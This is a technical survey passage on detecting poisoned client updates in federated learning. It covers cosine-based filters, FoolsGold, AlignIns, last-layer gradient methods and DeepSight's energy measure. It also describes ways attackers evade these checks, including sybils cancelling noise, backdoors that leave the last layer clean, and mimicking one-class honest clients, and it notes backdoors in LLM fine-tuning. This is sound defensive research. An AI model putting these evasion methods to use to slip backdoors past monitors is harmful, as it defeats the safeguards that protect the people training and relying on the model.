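Honest clients start from the same model and train on the same task, but after several steps of local training on different data, their updates may have little direction in common. *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* (2021) reports that when 50 clients per round trained a next-word predictor with federated averaging, the average cosine between their updates was close to zero, meaning the updates were almost orthogonal on average. Other tasks and server algorithms gave similar results. The length of the averaged update shrank in proportion to one over the square root of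 the number of clients, as it does for orthogonal vectors.

Near-orthogonality makes a lone attacker harder to notice and a group easier. Take the model of 11 million equally noisy weights from the previous section, and suppose that honest clients share no direction at all. A lone attacker with a shift of 168*s* has cosines around zero with everyone, like any honest client. Two attackers with the same shift have an expected cosine of

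$$\frac{168^2}{3317^2 + 168^2} \approx 0.0026$$

or more than eight standard deviations above zero. Euclidean distance has the opposite strengths. It exposed the lone attacker by three standard deviations, but the shared shift cancels when the server subtracts one malicious update from another, so the two attackers are no farther apart than two honest clients. Cosine distance also copes better with honest clients whose noise differs in scale, because it divides each client's length out.

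Colluding attackers also gain influence when honest updates are at right angles to each other. For example, a server might average 20 updates clipped to length 1, of which 5 are malicious and point the same way, while the 15 honest ones are at right angles to them and to each other. The malicious part of the average has length 5/20 = 0.25, and the honest part has length $\sqrt{15}/20$, or about 0.19. Clipping alone would therefore leave the attackers with the larger share of the result.

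Comparing a client's update with the average works less well as training converges. *Secure-CHG* (2026) argues that the average then shrinks towards zero, so tiny perturbations decide its direction. If the attacker imitates zero-mean noise, malicious and honest clients each have about an even chance of a negative cosine. This assumes that the average excludes the client being tested. If the average includes that client, and all *n* updates are orthogonal and equally long, the client's cosine with the average is $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.22 for 20 clients. This does not help the server separate the two groups, because the value is the same for malicious and honest clients.

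### Rejecting clients that point away from the rest

Most cosine detectors treat an unusual direction as suspicious. In *FLAME*, the server runs HDBSCAN on the pairwise cosine distances and requires a cluster to contain more than half the clients. At most one cluster can be that large, and the server rejects every client outside it. If groups of attackers with different backdoors form their own clusters, the server rejects those too, because none is large enough.

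The rule catches attackers who train heavily on the backdoor, with a large share of poisoned data or many local passes, because their updates point in a very different direction from the majority. It misses poisoned updates of ordinary angle and length, which constrain-and-scale can produce if the attacker's loss penalises cosine distance. Because such updates can get through, the server in *FLAME* adds random noise to the averaged model to weaken any backdoor they carry.

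Varied honest data is a problem for any outlier test, and it is the bigger difficulty here because near-orthogonal honest clients may form no tight majority. Fung and colleagues gave Multi-Krum the exact number of attackers, but it still removed honest clients when each held a single class, because the honest updates then varied more than the malicious ones. After clustering, Abacha and colleagues add a second check, on gradient alignment, to recover such clients. If an update fails both checks, the server replaces only the selected layers with scaled-down versions from honest clients and keeps the rest.

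*FLTrust* does not need an honest majority because it compares each client's update with the server's own. A client's trust score is the cosine similarity between the two updates, with negative values set to zero. The method requires the server to hold some clean data, and it gives low scores to honest clients whose data differ from the server's.

### Penalising clients that point the same way

Fung and colleagues proposed FoolsGold, a defence that treats similar updates as evidence of an attack. It targets sybils, which are multiple accounts controlled by one attacker. In a motivating experiment on handwritten digits, ten honest clients each held examples of a different digit, and the malicious clients held ones labelled as sevens. The attack success rate was 35.9% with one malicious client and 96.2% with two, because the two outnumbered the only honest client with ones. The two malicious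 clients shared a goal and sent similar updates, while the honest clients' updates differed.

The server works out each client's weight in five steps:

1. It adds up the client's updates over all rounds so far, because updates from a single round vary with the random choice of training examples.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between every pair of these sums, on the output layer only, giving more weight to parameters that matter more to the model's predictions. Let $v_i$ be client *i*'s highest similarity to any other client.
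3. It "pardons" clients that resemble an attacker by accident. If $v_j$ is larger than $v_i$, it multiplies client *i*'s similarity to client *j* by $v_i/v_j$.
4. It sets $\alpha_i$ to one minus the client's highest remaining similarity, then divides all the values by the largest, so at least one client keeps its full weight.
5. It replaces $\alpha_i$ with $\kappa\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i} + 0.5\right)$, limited to the range from 0 to 1. The constant κ sets how sharp the cut is.

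With κ = 1, a client gets no weight if its $\alpha_i$ after step 4 is below 0.38, and full weight if it is above 0.62. Suppose two sybils have a similarity of 0.95, and an honest client with data from the targeted class has a similarity of 0.7 to one of them. The sybils have an $\alpha_i$ of 0.05 and get no weight. Without pardoning, the honest client would have an $\alpha_i$ of 0.3 and also get no weight. Pardoning reduces its similarity to 0.7 × 0.7/0.95 = 0.52, so it gets about 44% of full weight if some other client has an $\alpha_i$ near 1.

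FoolsGold does not need most clients to be honest. On handwritten digits, it stopped 990 sybils from overpowering 10 honest clients. When Fung and colleagues tested label flipping with 5 sybils and 10 honest clients, the attack success rate stayed below 1% on both digits and faces for every mixture of shared and separate data they tried.

FoolsGold performs worst against a single attacker, because it detects attackers by how closely their updates resemble each other. Fung and colleagues suggest pairing it with an outlier detector. In one test, FoolsGold combined with Multi-Krum (set to expect one attacker) stopped five sybils and a lone attacker acting at the same time, which neither method managed by itself. FoolsGold can also mistake honest clients for colluders, and it wrongly penalised one in a network-intrusion dataset.

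Sybils can hide their similarity without weakening the attack. Two of them add the same noise vector ζ to their common update *a* with opposite signs, sending $a+\zeta$ and $a-\zeta$. The noise cancels in the average. If ζ is at right angles to *a*, the cosine between the two updates is

$$\frac{\|a\|^2 - \|\zeta\|^2}{\|a\|^2 + \|\zeta\|^2}$$

which is zero when *a* and ζ have equal length. This attack succeeded when the server compared all the parameters. When it compared only the most important 10% or fewer, the attack success rate fell to nearly zero, because the attackers had put the noise in parameters that did not matter. At 1%, honest clients began to look like colluders and accuracy suffered. Sybils can also monitor their own similarity and send poisoned updates only when it is low. With a very cautious threshold of 0.01, an attacker needed at least ten sybils for every honest client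 that held the targeted class.

Later results on backdoors are much less favourable. Xu and colleagues tested FoolsGold on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, 4 of them malicious with half their data poisoned. With evenly distributed data, an ordinary trigger backdoor succeeded 68.8% of the time, compared with 67.6% with no defence. Against Neurotoxin, in which attackers change only the weights that the previous round's average left nearly untouched, FoolsGold cut the success rate from 79.4% to 2.8%. They attribute this to the attackers' updates being more alike when restricted to the same weights. When the server sampled 20 of 100 clients per round, the ordinary backdoor succeeded 99.99% of the time against FoolsGold.

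*FedGraph* (2026) applies the idea to large language models. It reports that honest clients send widely dispersed fine-tuning updates, while malicious clients' updates stay similar because the clients share a backdoor objective. The server builds a graph that links clients whose similarity exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold cuts most links between honest clients but leaves the malicious ones connected.

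### Signs of the largest weights: AlignIns

A cosine reduces millions of weights to one number, and the weights with the largest changes dominate it. AlignIns therefore adds a comparison of signs, in which each of a client's important weights counts equally. Xu and colleagues describe the following procedure:

1. For each client, the server computes the cosine similarity between the update and the current global model.
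2. For each weight, it takes a vote on whether the clients increased or decreased it. The majority gives that weight's principal sign.
3. For each client, it picks the 30% of weights that the client changed most, and computes the share of them whose sign agrees with the principal sign. If a client's three largest changes are +, − and +, and the majority is + on all three, the score is 2/3.
4. It converts both measurements to a number of standard deviations from the clients' median, and keeps only clients within one standard deviation on both.
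5. It clips the remaining updates to their median length and averages them.

The server rejects clients that agree too closely with the principal sign as well as those that agree too little. Xu and colleagues tested attackers who copied the principal sign on every weight. Their perfect score of 1.0 made them outliers, and the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was only 1.8%.

A cut-off of one standard deviation is strict. If honest scores followed a normal distribution and the two measurements were independent, only about 47% of honest clients would pass both when nobody attacks. Even so, main-task accuracy without an attack was only slightly lower than with plain averaging on non-IID CIFAR-10 data (Dirichlet parameter 0.5), at 83.8% compared with 85.1%. The drop was larger on CIFAR-100, from 63.3% with plain averaging to 59.2%.

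The ablation on CIFAR-10, with an ordinary trigger backdoor and 20% malicious clients, shows how much each part contributes:

| Parts used | Attack success rate, IID | Attack success rate, non-IID |
|---|---|---|
| Signs only (top 30%) | 2.88% | 94.07% |
| Cosine only | 3.82% | 77.58% |
| Cosine and signs (top 70%) | 2.18% | 61.83% |
| Cosine and signs (top 50%) | 2.21% | 77.93% |
| Cosine and signs (top 30%) | 2.04% | 47.04% |
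| Cosine, signs (top 30%) and clipping | 2.44% | 1.70% |

With IID data, either the cosine or the signs alone is enough. With non-IID data, plain averaging had an attack success rate of 86.3%. The cosine alone barely lowered it, and the signs alone raised it. Using both reduced the rate to 47%, and adding clipping cut it to under 2%. Xu and colleagues did not include clipping on its own in this comparison, so it is unclear how much of the final result depends on the direction tests. The benefit of restricting the vote to the largest weights is also less clear than they suggest, since using 70% of the weights worked better than using 50%.

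The cut-offs also affected results on non-IID CIFAR-10. Widening both to two standard deviations raised the attack success rate to 57.5% for the ordinary backdoor and 81.3% for PGD. Tightening only the cosine cut-off, to half a standard deviation, also raised the PGD rate, from 2.3% to 63.6%, so a stricter filter is not always safer. CIFAR-100 results hardly changed with the cut-offs.

Under the default settings, AlignIns held up against a wide range of attacks. On strongly non-IID data (Dirichlet parameter 0.3), a backdoor with an optimised trigger succeeded 5.2% of the time against AlignIns, 61.0% against Bulyan and 94.0% without a defence. When 20% of clients mounted an untargeted attack, with the Dirichlet parameter at 0.5, accuracy was 85.0% with AlignIns and 13.0% with plain averaging. SignGuard, an older method that clusters clients by the proportions of positive, negative and zero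 signs in their updates, did about the same, with 84.7%. The theoretical guarantee for AlignIns requires that fewer than a third of the clients be malicious.

### Learning what honest cosines look like: GShield

The detectors so far decide what is normal from the clients in the current round, which may include many attackers. *GShield* proposes to learn it beforehand, from early "safe rounds" that are assumed to contain no attackers. In each safe round, the server computes cosine similarities between the clients' last-layer gradients, splits the clients into two groups with k-means and keeps the larger, denser group. It records the mean and standard deviation of that group's similarities, and averages them over the safe rounds to get μ and σ. In later rounds, it accepts a client with similarity score $\text{sim}_i$ only if

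$$\frac{|\text{sim}_i - \mu|}{\sigma} \le z_\alpha$$

where $z_\alpha$ is a fixed threshold. As in AlignIns, a client can fail by being too similar as well as too different.

The experiments used label flipping, 50 clients and non-IID data with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. The table gives the share of examples from the attacked class that the global model still classified correctly, with 25% malicious clients and five safe rounds.

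| Dataset | *GShield* | *FLAME* | Krum | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-Darknet2020 (network traffic) | 76.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 (network traffic) | 83.7% | 54.9% | 54.0% | 53.0% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing images) | 92.3% | 85.0% | 80.5% | 88.8% |
| EMNIST (handwritten digits) | 97.9% | 87.3% | 86.8% | 85.0% |

The advantage is very large on one dataset and moderate on the others. The other defences trained through the same attack-free rounds but did not use them to build a profile, so part of the gap comes from information that only one method used. Increasing the number of attack-free rounds from five to fifteen raised the figure to 91.2% on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 but lowered it to 62.3% on CIC-Darknet2020 and 88.4% on EMNIST.

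An attacker who joins during the safe rounds can distort the profile. A fixed μ and σ could also go out of date without any attack. Honest updates lose their common direction as the model converges, so honest clients would drift away from a profile the server learned early in training.

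## Gradients of the last layer

FoolsGold and *GShield* compare clients using only the last layer. For attacks that change labels, a short derivation shows why such a small part of the update can reveal the attacker.

### The error at each output neuron

The last layer of a classifier has one output neuron per class. It receives a list of features $a$, which the earlier layers compute from the input. Neuron $i$ turns them into a score $o_i = w_i \cdot a + b_i$, using its own weights $w_i$ and bias $b_i$. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities:

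$$p_i = \frac{e^{o_i}}{\sum_j e^{o_j}}$$

Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\log p_c$ for an example with label $c$. Substituting the softmax gives

$$L = -o_c + \log \sum_j e^{o_j}$$

The derivative of the second term with respect to $o_i$ is $p_i$. The first term contributes −1 if $i$ is the labelled class and nothing otherwise. If $y_i$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, the error at neuron $i$ is

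$$\delta_i = p_i - y_i$$

By the chain rule, the gradient is $\delta_i\,a$ for the neuron's weights and $\delta_i$ for its bias, so $\delta_i$ multiplies the neuron's whole row of the gradient. It is negative for the labelled class and positive for every other class. Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer base FL-Defender on this result.

Suppose a model sorts images into cats, dogs and birds. One picture of a dog has the features $a = (2, 1)$, and the model gives it a 70% probability of being a dog. An honest client labels the picture "dog" and a malicious client labels it "cat".

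| Output neuron | Probability | Error, label "dog" | Weight gradient | Error, label "cat" | Weight gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.2 | 0.2 | (0.4, 0.2) | −0.8 | (−1.6, −0.8) |
| Dog | 0.7 | −0.3 | (−0.6, −0.3) | 0.7 | (1.4, 0.7) |
| Bird | 0.1 | 0.1 | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.1 | (0.2, 0.1) |

The cat and dog rows change sign, while the bird row stays the same. The two gradients have a cosine of −0.90, so they point in nearly opposite directions, and the malicious one is 2.9 times as long.

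Flipping a label from dog to cat adds 1 to the dog neuron's error and subtracts 1 from the cat neuron's, whatever the model predicts. Honest errors shrink as the model improves, so once it is 98% sure of the dog and splits the rest evenly, the malicious gradient is about 57 times as long as the honest one. Label flipping is therefore easiest to see late in training, which is also when it does lasting damage. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) found in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* that models recovered when the flipping stopped after round 75 of 200. But the share of the attacked class that the CIFAR-10 model recognised was 12 percentage points lower on average when a malicious client took part in the final round.

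### Why a backdoor leaves a weaker mark

A backdoor attacker's clean pictures keep their correct labels, so they push the same gradient rows in the opposite direction from the triggered pictures. In the three-class example, suppose one dog picture in ten is labelled "cat" and carries a trigger the model has not yet learned. The average errors for cat, dog and bird are then (0.10, −0.20, 0.10), compared with (0.20, −0.30, 0.10) for an honest client. No row changes sign, and the cosine between the two gradients is 0.98. The cat row changes sign only when more than a fifth of the dog pictures carry the trigger.

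A backdoor's mark on the gradients also fades if the attack succeeds. Under label flipping, honest clients keep training on correctly labelled dogs, so the global model's predictions keep differing from the malicious labels and the errors stay large. Under a backdoor attack, honest clients hold no triggered pictures to counteract the malicious training. Once the global model classifies those pictures as cats, $p_i - y_i$ on them approaches zero, and so does their contribution to the gradient. Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer therefore expect backdoor gradients to stand out mainly in early rounds, before the global model has learned the trigger.

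### How much of the attack the layer holds

ResNet18's last layer takes 512 features, so with ten classes it has 10 × 513 = 5,130 of the model's roughly 11 million parameters. By the √(k/d) test, keeping only this layer helps if it holds more than about 2% of the attacker's squared shift, assuming all weights are equally noisy.

In *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022) had one client train ResNet18 on its CIFAR-10 images twice, once with the original labels and once with its cats relabelled as dogs. The table compares the two resulting updates, divided by the learning rate.

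| Part of the update | Length, honest | Length, labels flipped | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole update | 351,123 | 351,107 | 0.41° |
| Output layer | 72.9 | 100.2 | 69° |
| Cat and dog neurons | 23.4 | 64.4 | 115° |
| Other output neurons | 55.3 | 66.0 | 18° |

The two updates are almost identical overall, but the cat and dog rows point in partly opposite directions, as in the three-class example. These lengths and angles imply that the output layer accounts for 0.16% of the squared difference between the two updates, well below 2%.

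The layer still helps because its weights are much less noisy than the rest of the model's. It contains about one in 2,100 of the model's weights but contributes only 4 parts in 100 million of the honest update's squared length. If the noise in each part of the update is proportional to that part's length, the share of the squared difference that the layer must hold drops from 2% to about 0.0002%, which it exceeds by a wide margin. Keeping only the cat and dog neurons retains a fifth of the layer's weights and more than half of its squared difference, which is above the 45% required even if all weights are equally noisy.

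Selecting part of the update matters less for a small model. When Jebreel and colleagues plotted updates from a digit classifier with 22,000 parameters and evenly distributed data, honest and malicious clients separated whether the plot used the whole update or any part of it. With ResNet18, the whole updates of honest and malicious clients overlapped.

### FL-Defender: comparing clients by their similarities

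Even within the last layer, most rows are unrelated to an attack on two classes. FL-Defender therefore describes each client by how its last-layer gradient compares with everyone else's. The server carries out these steps in each round:

1. It computes the cosine similarity between the last-layer gradients of every pair of clients. With 20 clients, each client now has a list of 20 similarities.
2. It reduces each list to two numbers with PCA.
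3. It takes the median of each of the two numbers across clients. This gives a centre, which should lie among the honest clients as long as they form a large majority.
4. It computes the cosine between each client's pair of numbers and the centre, and adds the result to that client's running total from earlier rounds.
5. It subtracts the first quartile of all the totals from each total, sets negative results to zero, and divides by the largest. The results are the weights for averaging the updates.

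PCA normally subtracts the mean, so during an attack the origin lies between the honest and malicious clients. Honest clients then have cosines near 1 with the centre, and malicious clients have cosines towards −1. Without an attack, the origin lies in the middle of the honest clients and a single round's cosines mean little, which is a good reason to accumulate them over rounds.

The quartile step removes about a quarter of the clients even when no one is attacking. With 20 clients, it gives five zero weight, so at least one honest client loses its influence even if the scores rank all four attackers last. Running totals also favour clients that take part often. All 20 clients trained in every round of the experiments, but in a system that samples clients, an honest phone could fall below the quartile just because it is rarely online.

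Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer compared four representations on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, 4 of them malicious. They plotted each client's magnitude and its angle from the clients' centre, and judged the separation by eye. The non-IID data had a Dirichlet parameter of 1.

| Representation | Label flipping, IID | Backdoor, IID | Label flipping, non-IID | Backdoor, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers, two principal components | Not separated | Not separated | Not separated | Not separated |
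| Last layer, unshortened | Not separated | Not separated | Not separated | Not separated |
| Last layer, two principal components | Separated | Partly separated | Not separated | Not separated |
| Last-layer similarities, two principal components | Separated | Separated | Separated | Unclear |

Choosing the right layer was not enough, since the full last layer failed even with IID data. The second step, converting gradients to similarities, mattered when clients held different data.

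The label-flipping experiments tested the whole defence. Malicious clients relabelled dogs as cats, and the table gives the results on non-IID CIFAR-10.

| Method | Attack success rate, no attackers | Attack success rate, 4 of 20 malicious | Main-task accuracy, 4 of 20 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 14.9% | 29.6% | 75.2% |
| Multi-Krum (all layers) | 15.5% | 51.5% | 69.8% |
| FoolsGold (output layer) | 21.4% | 25.5% | 74.5% |
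| FL-Defender (last layer) | 11.8% | 16.6% | 74.2% |

Even a clean model mistakes about 15% of dogs for cats, so FL-Defender's 16.6% is close to normal. Multi-Krum did worse than no defence because it rejected honest clients and kept malicious ones. Plain averaging had the highest main-task accuracy of the four even though its attack success rate doubled, so overall accuracy would not have revealed the attack.

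In the backdoor tests, attackers added a white square to pictures of cars and relabelled them as planes. With IID data, FL-Defender performed similarly to a model trained without attackers, while the other defences failed. On non-IID CIFAR-10, every method did poorly, but FL-Defender reduced the attack success rate the most.

### Looking only at the attacked classes

Tolpegin and colleagues had already used only part of a layer. For a class that the server suspects is under attack, their method extracts the weights into that class's output neuron from every update, collects them over many rounds, standardises them and plots the first two principal components. They tested it with 50 clients, 5 per round, on CIFAR-10 and on clothing images. Updates from malicious clients formed a visibly separate cluster even when 2% of clients were malicious, and the clusters stayed apart when the plot covered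 rounds 10 to 200. They report plots but no detection rates, and they tested only on IID data. If the server does not know which class is under attack, it must repeat the analysis for each one.

Jebreel and colleagues removed that need in a method later published as LFighter. The derivation predicts that the two attacked neurons have the largest gradients, so the server adds up the length of each neuron's gradient over all clients and keeps the two neurons with the largest totals. K-means then splits the clients into two groups based on their gradients for these two neurons. Each group's score is its share of the clients multiplied by the typical widest angle between its members, and the server rejects the group with the lower score. Small, tight groups score low, on the same reasoning as in FoolsGold. In their experiments on digits, CIFAR-10 and film reviews, the method worked with up to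 50% malicious clients.

### Length, alignment and class totals

A server can compare clients on a few numbers computed from the last-layer gradient instead of on the whole gradient. *DeMAC* (Yang, Gu and He) uses only the gradient's length, measured after each client's first pass over its data, and removes the clients with the longest gradients. The server must know how many clients are malicious, and it needs validation data to tell when the global model's accuracy has settled, which is when the defence starts.

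Yang and colleagues' proof that scaling the update does not affect the score assumes that the score depends only on the client's data and its unscaled model. If the server instead derived the gradient from the submitted update, the gradient's length would grow with the scaling factor, and an attacker could also shrink that length.

DeMAC kept the attack success rate of most backdoors low, but it failed when the Dirichlet parameter was 0.1. Timing partly caused the failure. On CIFAR-10, DeMAC worked at 0.1 if the attack came only at round 600, when the model had stabilised, and on digits it worked if the server began checking earlier.

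*Secure Federated Learning against Model Poisoning Attacks via Client Filtering* (Yaldiz, Zhang and Avestimehr, 2023) presents CosDefense, which makes the same comparison as AlignIns but on the last layer instead of the whole update. The server computes the absolute cosine similarity between each client's last-layer update and the global model's last-layer weights, then rejects every client whose value is above the average. Yaldiz and colleagues argue that as training converges, honest updates become less aligned with the global weights while malicious updates become more aligned. Unless all values are equal, some client is always above the average, so the rule rejects clients even when nobody attacks.

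The CosDefense experiments used an untargeted attack called inner product manipulation, in which malicious updates turn the average against the true gradient. With 30% malicious clients, CosDefense ended at 52.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The median with clipping ended at 20.9%, and Krum and plain averaging ended at 10%, which is no better than guessing. On digits, CosDefense reached 83.4%, and the others stayed below 20%. The experiments did not include label flipping or backdoors, so they provide little evidence about how well CosDefense works against those attacks.

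FedGrad, by Nguyen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *FedGrad*, is aimed at backdoors. The server adds up each row of the last-layer weight gradient, which leaves one total per class, and keeps the bias gradients as well. For ten classes, this makes 20 numbers per client. FedGrad then works in three stages:

- **Soft filter.** The server subtracts the clients' average last-layer weights from each client's, and takes the cosine between the result and the average gradient. It averages each client's scores over past rounds and flags those above the median, or above 0.5 if the median is higher.
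- **Hard filter.** In later rounds, the server also computes the similarities between clients' class totals and splits the clients into two groups with k-means. It trusts the group containing the client whose model lies closest to its neighbours, a test borrowed from Krum.
- **Trust scores.** A client scores 0.25 in a round when either filter flags it and 1 otherwise. The server readmits a flagged client whose average is above 0.75, which means that the filters flagged it in fewer than a third of its rounds.

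The main tests used backdoors built on rare inputs, with 25% malicious clients and non-IID data. On CIFAR-10, where the attackers only poisoned their training data, the attack success rate was 5.1% with FedGrad, 12.8% with Krum and 71.4% with plain averaging. A separate test of the components shows how much depends on catching every attacker:

| Stages used | Malicious clients rejected | Honest clients rejected | Attack success rate |
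|---|---|---|---|
| Soft filter | 95% | 36% | 48.2% |
| Hard filter | 68% | 35% | 76.0% |
| Both filters | 100% | 43% | 3.0% |
| Both filters and trust scores | 100% | 30% | 2.5% |

Missing 5% of the malicious clients left the backdoor working almost half the time. Detecting all of them wrongly flagged nearly a third of the honest clients, partly because the soft filter's threshold can never be higher than the median, so it flags about half of each round's participants. FedGrad succeeded on non-IID CIFAR-10, where FL-Defender struggled, partly because it faced a different attack. Nguyen and colleagues' malicious clients all drew on the same data distribution and poisoned a third of their data, so their gradients were strong and similar.

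### Later tests with 40% malicious clients

*AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) reran several of these methods on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, 8 of them malicious. The attackers swapped labels in pairs across all ten classes, so the attack targeted every output neuron. The table gives main-task accuracy averaged over all 100 rounds.

| Method | What the server examines | IID | Non-IID (Dirichlet 1) |
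|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | Nothing | 47.2% | 51.0% |
| Multi-Krum | Whole update | 32.9% | 44.1% |
| Median of each weight | Whole update | 63.9% | 60.9% |
| FoolsGold | Output layer | 70.1% | 56.0% |
| Tolpegin and colleagues | One class's weights | 70.3% | 53.6% |
| LFighter | Two output neurons | 70.0% | 64.6% |
| AntiFLipper | Accuracy reported by clients | 70.1% | 68.2% |

With IID data, the three last-layer methods performed almost equally well and far better than the whole-update methods. With non-IID data, Tolpegin and colleagues' method, which had appeared to separate clients cleanly in their plots, was barely better than no defence, and the median outperformed both it and FoolsGold. LFighter's performance dropped the least of the three last-layer methods.

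AntiFLipper has each client measure the global model's accuracy on its own labels, and the server gradually excludes clients that keep reporting low values, without inspecting their updates. The reported accuracy reflects the same disagreement between $p_i$ and $y_i$ that produces the last-layer signal. A malicious client could report a false value, so Rahman and colleagues assume protected software on the client's device.

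Most newer defences still use the last layer as one part of their method. Rahman and colleagues describe FLGT (2025), which derives a trusted direction from similarities among last-layer updates, and FedAlign (2026), which combines gradients with accuracy and distribution checks. Abacha and colleagues select layers that need not include the last one.

### Where the signal fails

An honest client with few classes, like the clinic that sees almost only one disease, can closely resemble an attacker. In the three-class model, a client that holds only cat pictures, which the model classifies with probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for bird, has errors of (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). A malicious client that relabels half of its dog pictures as cats has the same average errors. The two clients differ only in the features that multiply those errors, since one trained on cats and the other on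 dogs. Complete rows of the gradient preserve this difference, but FedGrad's class totals add the features together, and in this simplified case the two clients' totals point in exactly the same direction.

Yaldiz and colleagues found that when ten honest clients trained separately on non-IID digits, their models differed most in the last layer. That layer responds to the mix of labels in a client's data, whether or not an attacker produced it.

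Jebreel and colleagues tested the extreme case where each of 100 clients held a single digit and 4 of the 10 clients with sevens relabelled them as ones. The malicious clients' gradients fell right beside those of the honest clients that held ones. For such data, LFighter uses HDBSCAN and compares clusters that have the same largest neuron, rejecting the smaller one. This works only if there are fewer attackers than honest clients holding the target class. The server also rejects any client that HDBSCAN leaves unassigned, so it would discard the update of an honest client that alone held a rare class. To choose between its two procedures, the server needs to know how uneven the data are. It can infer this from the bias gradients, which are negative for the classes a client holds, but doing so reveals private information about the client.

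An attacker can also plant a backdoor without poisoning the last layer. The attacker trains the earlier layers, which compute the features, to give triggered images the features of the target class, and the existing output weights then assign those images to that class. If the attacker also submits the last layer of an honestly trained model, no method that examines only that layer can distinguish the attacker from an honest client. DeepSight tests a version of this attack with a frozen output layer, which the next section covers.

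Examining only the last layer helps less when the model has many classes. With 1,000 classes, ResNet18's last layer has 513,000 parameters, and to pass the equal-noise test it must hold about 21% of the attacker's squared shift, instead of 2% with ten classes. The shift is also smaller, because a client with balanced data that flips one class mislabels only a thousandth of its examples instead of a tenth. Isolating the two attacked rows would restore most of the contrast, but they are harder to find among many classes. For a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 words, Tolpegin and colleagues' procedure would need 100,000 separate analyses to cover every possible target.

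## Update energy per output neuron and output ratios in DeepSight

A client's last-layer update also shows roughly which labels the client trained on. DeepSight, the defence by Rieger and colleagues, uses this to estimate how varied each client's training data is. It looks for clients that trained mostly on one or a few labels, rather than rejecting clients merely for differing from the others, so an honest client with unusual data can pass if that data covers enough labels.

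### Energy and its normalised share

For any training example, the errors at the output neurons add up to zero. The neuron for the example's label therefore receives as large a push as all the other neurons together, in the opposite direction. A label that occurs often usually causes a large change in its own neuron. DeepSight measures this change as the neuron's energy. For client *k* and output neuron *i*,

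$$E_{k,i} = |\Delta b_{k,i}| + \sum_h |\Delta w_{k,i,h}|$$

where $\Delta b_{k,i}$ is the change in the neuron's bias and the $\Delta w_{k,i,h}$ are the changes in its weights. In ResNet18, which has 512 features per neuron, the energy adds up 513 absolute changes.

Energies also depend on how long and how fast a client trained, so the server converts them into shares. It squares them first, which emphasises the large ones. With *P* output neurons, the normalised update energy, or NEUP, of neuron *i* is

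$$C_{k,i} = \frac{E_{k,i}^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{P} E_{k,j}^2}$$

Ten neurons with equal energies have a NEUP of 0.1 each. If one of them has three times the energy of each of the others, its NEUP is 9/18, or 0.5.

Scaling an update leaves its NEUPs unchanged. If a client multiplies its whole update by λ, every absolute change grows by the factor |λ|, and so does every energy. The new NEUP is

$$\frac{(|\lambda| E_{k,i})^2}{\sum_j (|\lambda| E_{k,j})^2} = \frac{\lambda^2 E_{k,i}^2}{\lambda^2 \sum_j E_{k,j}^2} = C_{k,i}$$

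Without the normalisation, one malicious client could submit an update with very large energies to make its accomplices' energies look ordinary by comparison. However, the proof also holds for negative λ, so a client that flips the sign of its update has the same NEUPs. NEUPs therefore cannot reveal this untargeted attack.

### Counting Threshold Exceedings

The server next counts how many output neurons changed appreciably. It sets a separate threshold for each client,

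$$\xi_k = \max\left(0.01,\ \frac{1}{P}\right)\cdot \max_i C_{k,i}$$

and the client's Threshold Exceedings are the number of neurons with a NEUP above $\xi_k$. The server takes the median count over all clients and flags every client whose count is below half of it. With ten classes, the factor in the threshold is 0.1.

| Client | Energies of the ten neurons | Largest NEUP | Threshold | Threshold Exceedings |
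|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied labels | 5, 4, 6, 5, 4, 5, 6, 4, 5, 5 | 36/245 = 0.147 | 0.0147 | 10 |
| One dominant label | 9, and 1 for each of the others | 81/90 = 0.9 | 0.09 | 1 |

In the first row, even the smallest NEUP (16/245, or 0.065) passes the threshold. In the second, nine neurons fall below it, each with a NEUP of only 0.011. If most clients resemble the first one, the median number of neurons that pass is 10 and the cut-off is 5, so the server flags the second client.

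The normalisation doesn't affect this count, because a client's NEUPs and its threshold share the same denominator. A neuron counts if its energy is more than $\sqrt{\max(0.01, 1/P)}$ of the client's largest energy. That fraction is 32% with ten classes and 10% with a hundred or more. If honest training gives each of ten neurons an energy of 5, an attacker can therefore raise the target neuron's energy to almost 16 before the other nine drop out of the count.

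The median protects the cut-off as long as fewer than half the clients are malicious, because the median then cannot fall below the lowest honest count. Malicious clients can still pass the filter by a small margin. In tests on network traffic from household devices, honest clients with data from one device, the Ednet Gateway, averaged 57 exceedings, and the cut-off was 29. Most malicious clients had counts just above 29, and the filter removed none of them.

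Rieger and colleagues also varied the factor of 0.01. Lowering it mainly raised the malicious clients' counts, because many honest NEUPs already passed the threshold, and the server missed more attackers. Raising it reduced the honest counts and caused false alarms. Above about 0.05, the honest counts fell so far that the cut-off dropped too, and the server again missed attackers.

### An honest client with one class

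Suppose an honest client holds pictures of a single class, and the model gives that class a probability of 82% and spreads the other 18% evenly over the remaining nine. The error is −0.18 at the labelled neuron and 0.02 at each of the others. The features that multiply these errors are never negative in ResNet18, so the labelled neuron's energy is nine times that of each other neuron. This is the second row of the table, and the server flags the client.

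Spreading the remaining probability unevenly doesn't raise the client's count much. The energies of the other nine neurons add up to the energy of the labelled one, so at most three of them can exceed 32% of it. Including the labelled neuron, the count is at most 4.

A client training a backdoor can produce the same numbers as the honest client with one class. Suppose a malicious client puts its trigger on equal numbers of pictures from the nine other classes, and the global model is still sure of their true classes. Each picture has an error of −1 at the target neuron and +1 at the neuron of its true class. The average error is then −1 at the target neuron and about 0.11 at each of the others, which is again a ratio of 9 to 1 in size. If the malicious client's clean data adds little, no threshold on the NEUPs can separate the two clients.

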